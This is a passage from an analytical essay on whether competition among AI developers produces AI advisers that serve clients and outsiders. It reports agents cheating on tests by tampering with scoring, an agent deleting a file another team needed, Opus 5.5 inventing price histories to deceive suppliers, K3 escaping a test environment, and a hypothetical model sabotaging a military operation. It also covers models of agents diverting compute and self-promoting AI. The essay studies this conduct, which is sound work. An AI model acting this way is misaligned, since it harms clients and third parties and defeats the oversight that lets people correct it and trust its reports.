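The designers would have to choose the chance of discovery and the size of the penalties, so a test with one setting would mostly reflect their assumptions. They should run it with many settings and report where the answer changes. For the invented retailer and factory, simple arithmetic already gives those thresholds, such as a 28% chance of discovery for the hidden fee. The simulation would add what arithmetic can't, including how often real models find harmful plans, how well they hide them, and whether customers who leave come back.

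It would also need many more runs than researchers have used so far. If profits vary as much between runs as Sonnet's did in CoffeeBench, detecting a $1,000 difference with 80% reliability would take about 390 runs of each of the four combinations. At CoffeeBench's average of $124 a run, that would cost roughly $195,000. If profits vary as little as Astra's did, 19 runs of each would be enough, at a total cost of less than $10,000. Both estimates are rough because each is based on the variation among only three runs.

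## Whether competition leaves AI developers a choice

The fifth premise is that competition among AI developers is strong enough for clients' preferences to determine which advisers survive. Individual users like agreement and dislike refusals, and companies want agents that won't get them sued. If competition is fierce, developers have to supply what these clients want. A developer that wanted its adviser to protect the people downstream of the factory would have to give that up or lose its customers. If competition is weaker, a developer can choose to make its adviser more scrupulous than clients would like. The argument that markets will select for aligned advisers therefore needs fierce competition, but anyone who doubts that clients reward concern for outsiders has reason to hope competition is weaker.

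### Why a developer's choices might not last

MacAskill and Davidson argue that the character of AI systems, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty or obedience, will have a large effect on society. They also present the main objection, that competition and human instructions will override whatever character developers choose today.

According to this objection, the pursuit of profit, satisfied users and military power pushes every leading developer towards much the same product. That product would be as helpful as possible, with no refusals in some settings and perhaps some sycophancy. Developers might instead let customers adjust a model's character. Characters would then vary a good deal, but customers would choose them rather than developers.

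Clients' instructions further limit how much an AI adviser's character matters. A client set on something unethical can ignore the adviser's objections or tell it to behave differently. If that fails, the client can split the job into innocent-looking parts, rewrite the model's standing instructions or retrain it. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company deciding how much computing power to spend on safety research. The company's AI might nudge the decision, but people would make it, and market forces and the leaders' priorities would matter far more.

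Instructions change models' conduct a good deal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that telling 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity test, in increasingly strict terms, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. The sales assistants in *The Missing Red Line* also behaved very differently from one another under the same instructions. A developer's training evidently still affects how a model behaves after a client has instructed it.

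On a stronger version of the objection, developers have hardly any influence. Companies that don't give customers what they want lose business to those that do, and the law restricts all of them. Competition and law already shape the AI products on sale, and may continue to do so as AI becomes more capable. On this view, people who care about the values of future AI should worry less about the virtues of particular chief executives and more about market structure and regulation. The view allows for exceptions, since training AI is so expensive that a few companies may dominate, or a government may take over.

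If this is right, outsiders depend almost entirely on the law for protection. The factory's customers have little reason to ask for an adviser that protects the river, so only regulation would lead developers to build one.

### How tightly competition binds

MacAskill and Davidson reply first that competition constrains developers only loosely. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same industry, and only a handful of developers are likely to lead in advanced AI. At the crucial time there might be just one, with no close rival. Users' preferences also leave developers a lot of choice. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only weak views about how to think the question through, and would be happy with many kinds of answer.

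Some arithmetic supports their doubt that markets would have time to remove choices that are only slightly less profitable. Suppose a scrupulous and an unscrupulous adviser start with equal numbers of clients, and the unscrupulous one's clientele grows faster by s a year. After t years,

scrupulous clients / unscrupulous clients = e^(−s × t)

If the scrupulous adviser's use grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival's, its share takes about 220 years to fall from a half to a tenth. If the gap is 50 points, the same fall takes a little over four years. Selection through clients' profits is probably close to the slow case, because most firms' growth depends very little on their adviser's scruples. Selection could be much faster if it works through clients switching advisers.

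Some changes to an AI's character may also cost its developer almost nothing but do a lot of good. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers hardly ever choose an assistant for how it would behave in one, although its behaviour could matter enormously. An assistant that encourages users to reflect on their values may annoy them slightly, but not enough to make them switch.

This reply applies better to a developer's average customer than to the factory's owner, who can take a refused request to another supplier. A refusal that costs the developer little money can keep it from contributing to the harm without preventing the harm.

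Early choices may also shape what customers later want. MacAskill and Davidson think people could come to expect ethical commitments from AI and be horrified when it helps with something unethical, or they could come to see AI as an extension of their own will and expect it to help with anything legal. Either expectation could sustain itself, because companies would design AI to meet it and regulators would respond to it. Early choices could also last because each generation of AI helps develop the next, and employees resist changing what they have done before.

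AI companies could plausibly lead the public to demand higher ethical standards from them, but the evidence for this is indirect. MacAskill and Davidson point out that public attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition changed a great deal. These cases show that public opinion can change, but not that the companies selling a product can get the public to demand more of them.

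In their last reply, MacAskill and Davidson accept that outside pressure will come. No American government will want an AI that might try to overthrow it, and China's leaders won't want other countries' armies to have AI that would help overthrow them. Once AI is capable of such things, powerful people will make demands about its behaviour, probably haphazardly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was arguably an early case. MacAskill and Davidson would rather have developers agree on rules with those people in advance, which they call "compromise alignment".

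They illustrate the danger with an imagined model of exemplary character that sabotages a military operation it reasonably believes is unjust. The president calls it a dangerous ideological weapon, and the armed forces replace it with a rival that simply follows orders. In the better version, the model follows clear rules that both parties helped to write, and it assists with the operation. A model with more modest scruples can therefore stay in use where one with stronger scruples would be replaced. But the compromise is among "those with hard power", a group that seldom includes people who drink from a polluted river.

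### When rival providers cancel each other's biases

Economists and computer scientists have built formal models to study whether competition produces aligned AI. They reach different answers partly because they define "aligned" differently.

The most encouraging result is by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. A user consults several AI providers, none of which wants exactly what the user wants. The key condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own:

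w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u

Here u is how much the user values an outcome, each U is how much one provider values it, the weights w add up to 1, and c is a constant.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, each with its own sponsored model, and each model's aim is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The two aims average to health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. A constant bonus can't affect the choice, so the average aim matches the doctor's.

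If the doctor were getting worse advice than an honest model would give, any provider could switch to honest advice and the doctor would follow it. That would raise the average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one of them would gain by switching. Competition therefore keeps bad advice from lasting, and the doctor does as well as with a perfectly loyal model. If the average of the providers' aims differs from the doctor's by up to ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

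The condition can fail because competition cancels the biases on which providers differ but may not remove those they share. In the example, suppose the patient may need no drug at all. Both sponsors gain when the doctor prescribes something, so a bias of 0.1 towards prescribing remains in the average.

Collina and colleagues tested whether averages of this kind exist. For one test, they wrote instructions that stood for a person's moral views, made 100 rewordings, and had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each. The best mix of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version did. (A mix can always put all its weight on the best version, so it was bound to do at least as well, and the finding is the size of the improvement.)

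The main results also assume that users know how each model behaves and make the best use of it, which the clients of financial advisers could not do. A variant assumes only that the user tests every provider and picks the best one, as a company might before signing a contract.

The theorem concerns direct alignment, which counts only the user's interests. If the user is the factory, competition can leave the river unprotected. Suppose nine providers object to dumping waste and a tenth cares only about its client's profit. The factory can put all the weight on the tenth, so the condition holds exactly, and competition gives the factory the advice it would get from a perfectly loyal adviser. In this model, an ethical objection can survive competition only if every provider available to the client shares it.

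### When prices restrain an agent

In Pinter's model, where market prices discourage an AI agent from diverting computing capacity to an unauthorised task, the agent keeps diverting capacity until

(share of profit that firms expect to keep) × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = gain in the agent's private score from one more unit of diversion

A shared risk of loss lowers the first term. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all output, firms expect to keep 95% of their profits. If agents across the economy divert more and the chance rises to 50%, firms expect to keep only 75%. Useful work is then worth less to each agent, while its private score is worth as much as before, so the agent diverts still more.

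The same mechanism of prices and risk can therefore sustain either of two stable states, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied only the low-diversion state. This is a rough check at best, because nobody has measured how much a real agent values its private score.

The outsiders in this model are other firms and workers, who suffer if the disaster happens. Each owner takes that risk as given when buying AI, although everyone's purchases together increase it. In the simplest version of the economy, owners buy too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. In an example with two industries, they buy too little in one of them. Paying to monitor the agents doesn't always help. When every firm does it, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly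 undoes the benefit.

### When selection acts on the AI's aims

In other models, the AI's aims can change. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2023) considers firms that use AI both to produce goods and to produce and promote more AI. A machine that steers production towards making more machines can spread even if it serves people badly. In this model, unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, these self-promoting machines displace the aligned ones, and the only stable outcome leaves people with catastrophically little to consume.

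In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned after humans have lost all control. In the model, agents grow hops or barley, trade with each other to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to use for expansion. When a farm dies, the agents that use more beer for expansion are more likely to take it over. An agent that gives away half its beer has half as much to use for expansion as one that keeps it all. If one agent in 100 started out selfish and every farm changed hands each round, selfish agents would be in the majority after seven rounds.

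Generous agents can fight back by refusing to trade with selfish ones, since nobody can make beer alone. In simulations with language-model agents, this kept humans supplied for longer, but the selfish agents still won eventually. The strictest agents also refused to trade with anyone less strict than themselves. They lasted longer but then collapsed faster, because once outnumbered, they had few trading partners and still gave beer away. "Pragmatic" agents did best. They share their beer and shun selfish agents only while they form a large enough majority.

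This model comes closest to the factory case, because the humans get their beer without buying anything and nobody profits from supplying them. It also depends on agents seeing each other's principles before they trade. A company choosing an AI supplier can see test results and published rules, but it can hardly see the AI's real aims.

Both models may exaggerate the danger for today's market, where developers decide which AI systems to train and customers decide which to buy. *The Selfish Machine* compares this to animal breeding. It argues that people might select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market, and that the danger becomes grave only if AI systems reproduce without human supervision. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that alignment can spread even when it puts AI systems at a disadvantage, if people favour aligned systems when they restore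 AI after a shock. The effect weakens if people also restore unaligned systems, or if AI can restore itself.

Breeders choose the traits they want, though, and have bred guard dogs as well as lapdogs. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), another model of this kind, the agent's users provide the rewards, so a factory owner who rewards obedience gets an adviser that obeys.

| Model | Aligned with whom | What has to hold | Where outsiders come in |
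|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues | The user | A mix of the providers' aims is close to the user's | Nowhere |
| Pinter | The firm's owner | The agent values profit, and the shared risk stays low | They bear a risk that no owner acts on |
| Ely and Szentes | Efficient production | AI systems are perfectly transparent | As consumers |
| Chassang | Humans in general | Agents see each other's principles, and enforcers are in the majority | They are the beneficiaries |

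### How differently the models on sale behave

Rival AI models behave differently, which suggests that competition does not bind their developers tightly. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

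OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance could explain part of the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan's figure for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, was 8.0%, so Google sells both a fairly reliable agent and the one that cheated most often.

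This fairly strongly supports the view that competition is loose, because most of this cheating harms the client. Companies have good reason to avoid an agent that pretends to have finished its work. If agents that often do this are still on sale, the pressure to protect people who aren't clients must be even weaker.

Buyers may not have known this, however. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, and that the tracker should help companies judge the risks of adopting a model. If Grok and Gemini Flash cheat much less a year from now, or have lost business customers to more reliable rivals, competition will look stronger than it does today. Some buyers may also accept an unreliable model because it is cheap or fast.

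OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most successful developers, took the top seven places. Customers may have rewarded them for reliability, or their success may have paid for more careful training. The same question of cause and effect arises with ethical firms and profit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating differently, using an AI monitor to review what models did in cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that five earlier models from the same two companies tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1% of these runs. The two tests are too different to show whether the companies have improved. But the institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and not just on how capable the model is, which leaves developers a good deal of choice.

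A model that rarely cheats its client may still cheat other people for its client's benefit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5, when told to make money, invented price histories to deceive its suppliers. The tracker is therefore better evidence of direct alignment than of social alignment.

### A cheap restraint and an expensive one

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recently limited its own product to protect outsiders. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while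 a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

The restraint doesn't seem to have hurt the product. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, six weeks after its launch. Most customers want a model that writes software and few want one that breaks into it, so the restraint is what MacAskill and Davidson mean by a cheap change.

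Moonshot may have had other motives, since K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. The cut also benefits outsiders less than it appears to, because DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. Someone looking for a free hacking tool could use that model instead, just as the factory could turn to the tenth provider.

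Moonshot's open models were also among the worst on Gray Swan's cheating test. A developer can evidently take some care to protect strangers and still sell an agent that cheats its own clients.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that the developer that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

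Critics responded in November with a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who want AI development to go faster.

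Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would have kept going whatever it did. But Anthropic is one of the leaders, so its speed gives the others a reason not to stop. If every developer reasons this way, none of them pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause to a race.

Chassang's pragmatic agents similarly restrain themselves only when enough others do. While they are in the minority, humans get no more beer from them than from the selfish agents, even if, as Chassang argues, a principle can keep its meaning when its holders suspend it to survive. Likewise, a developer that will pause only alongside its rivals protects nobody until a law or an agreement commits them to pausing too.

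Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month, so it was willing to lose a large customer over a principle. A pause would have risked losing nearly all its customers, who could have moved to newer models from developers that had not paused.
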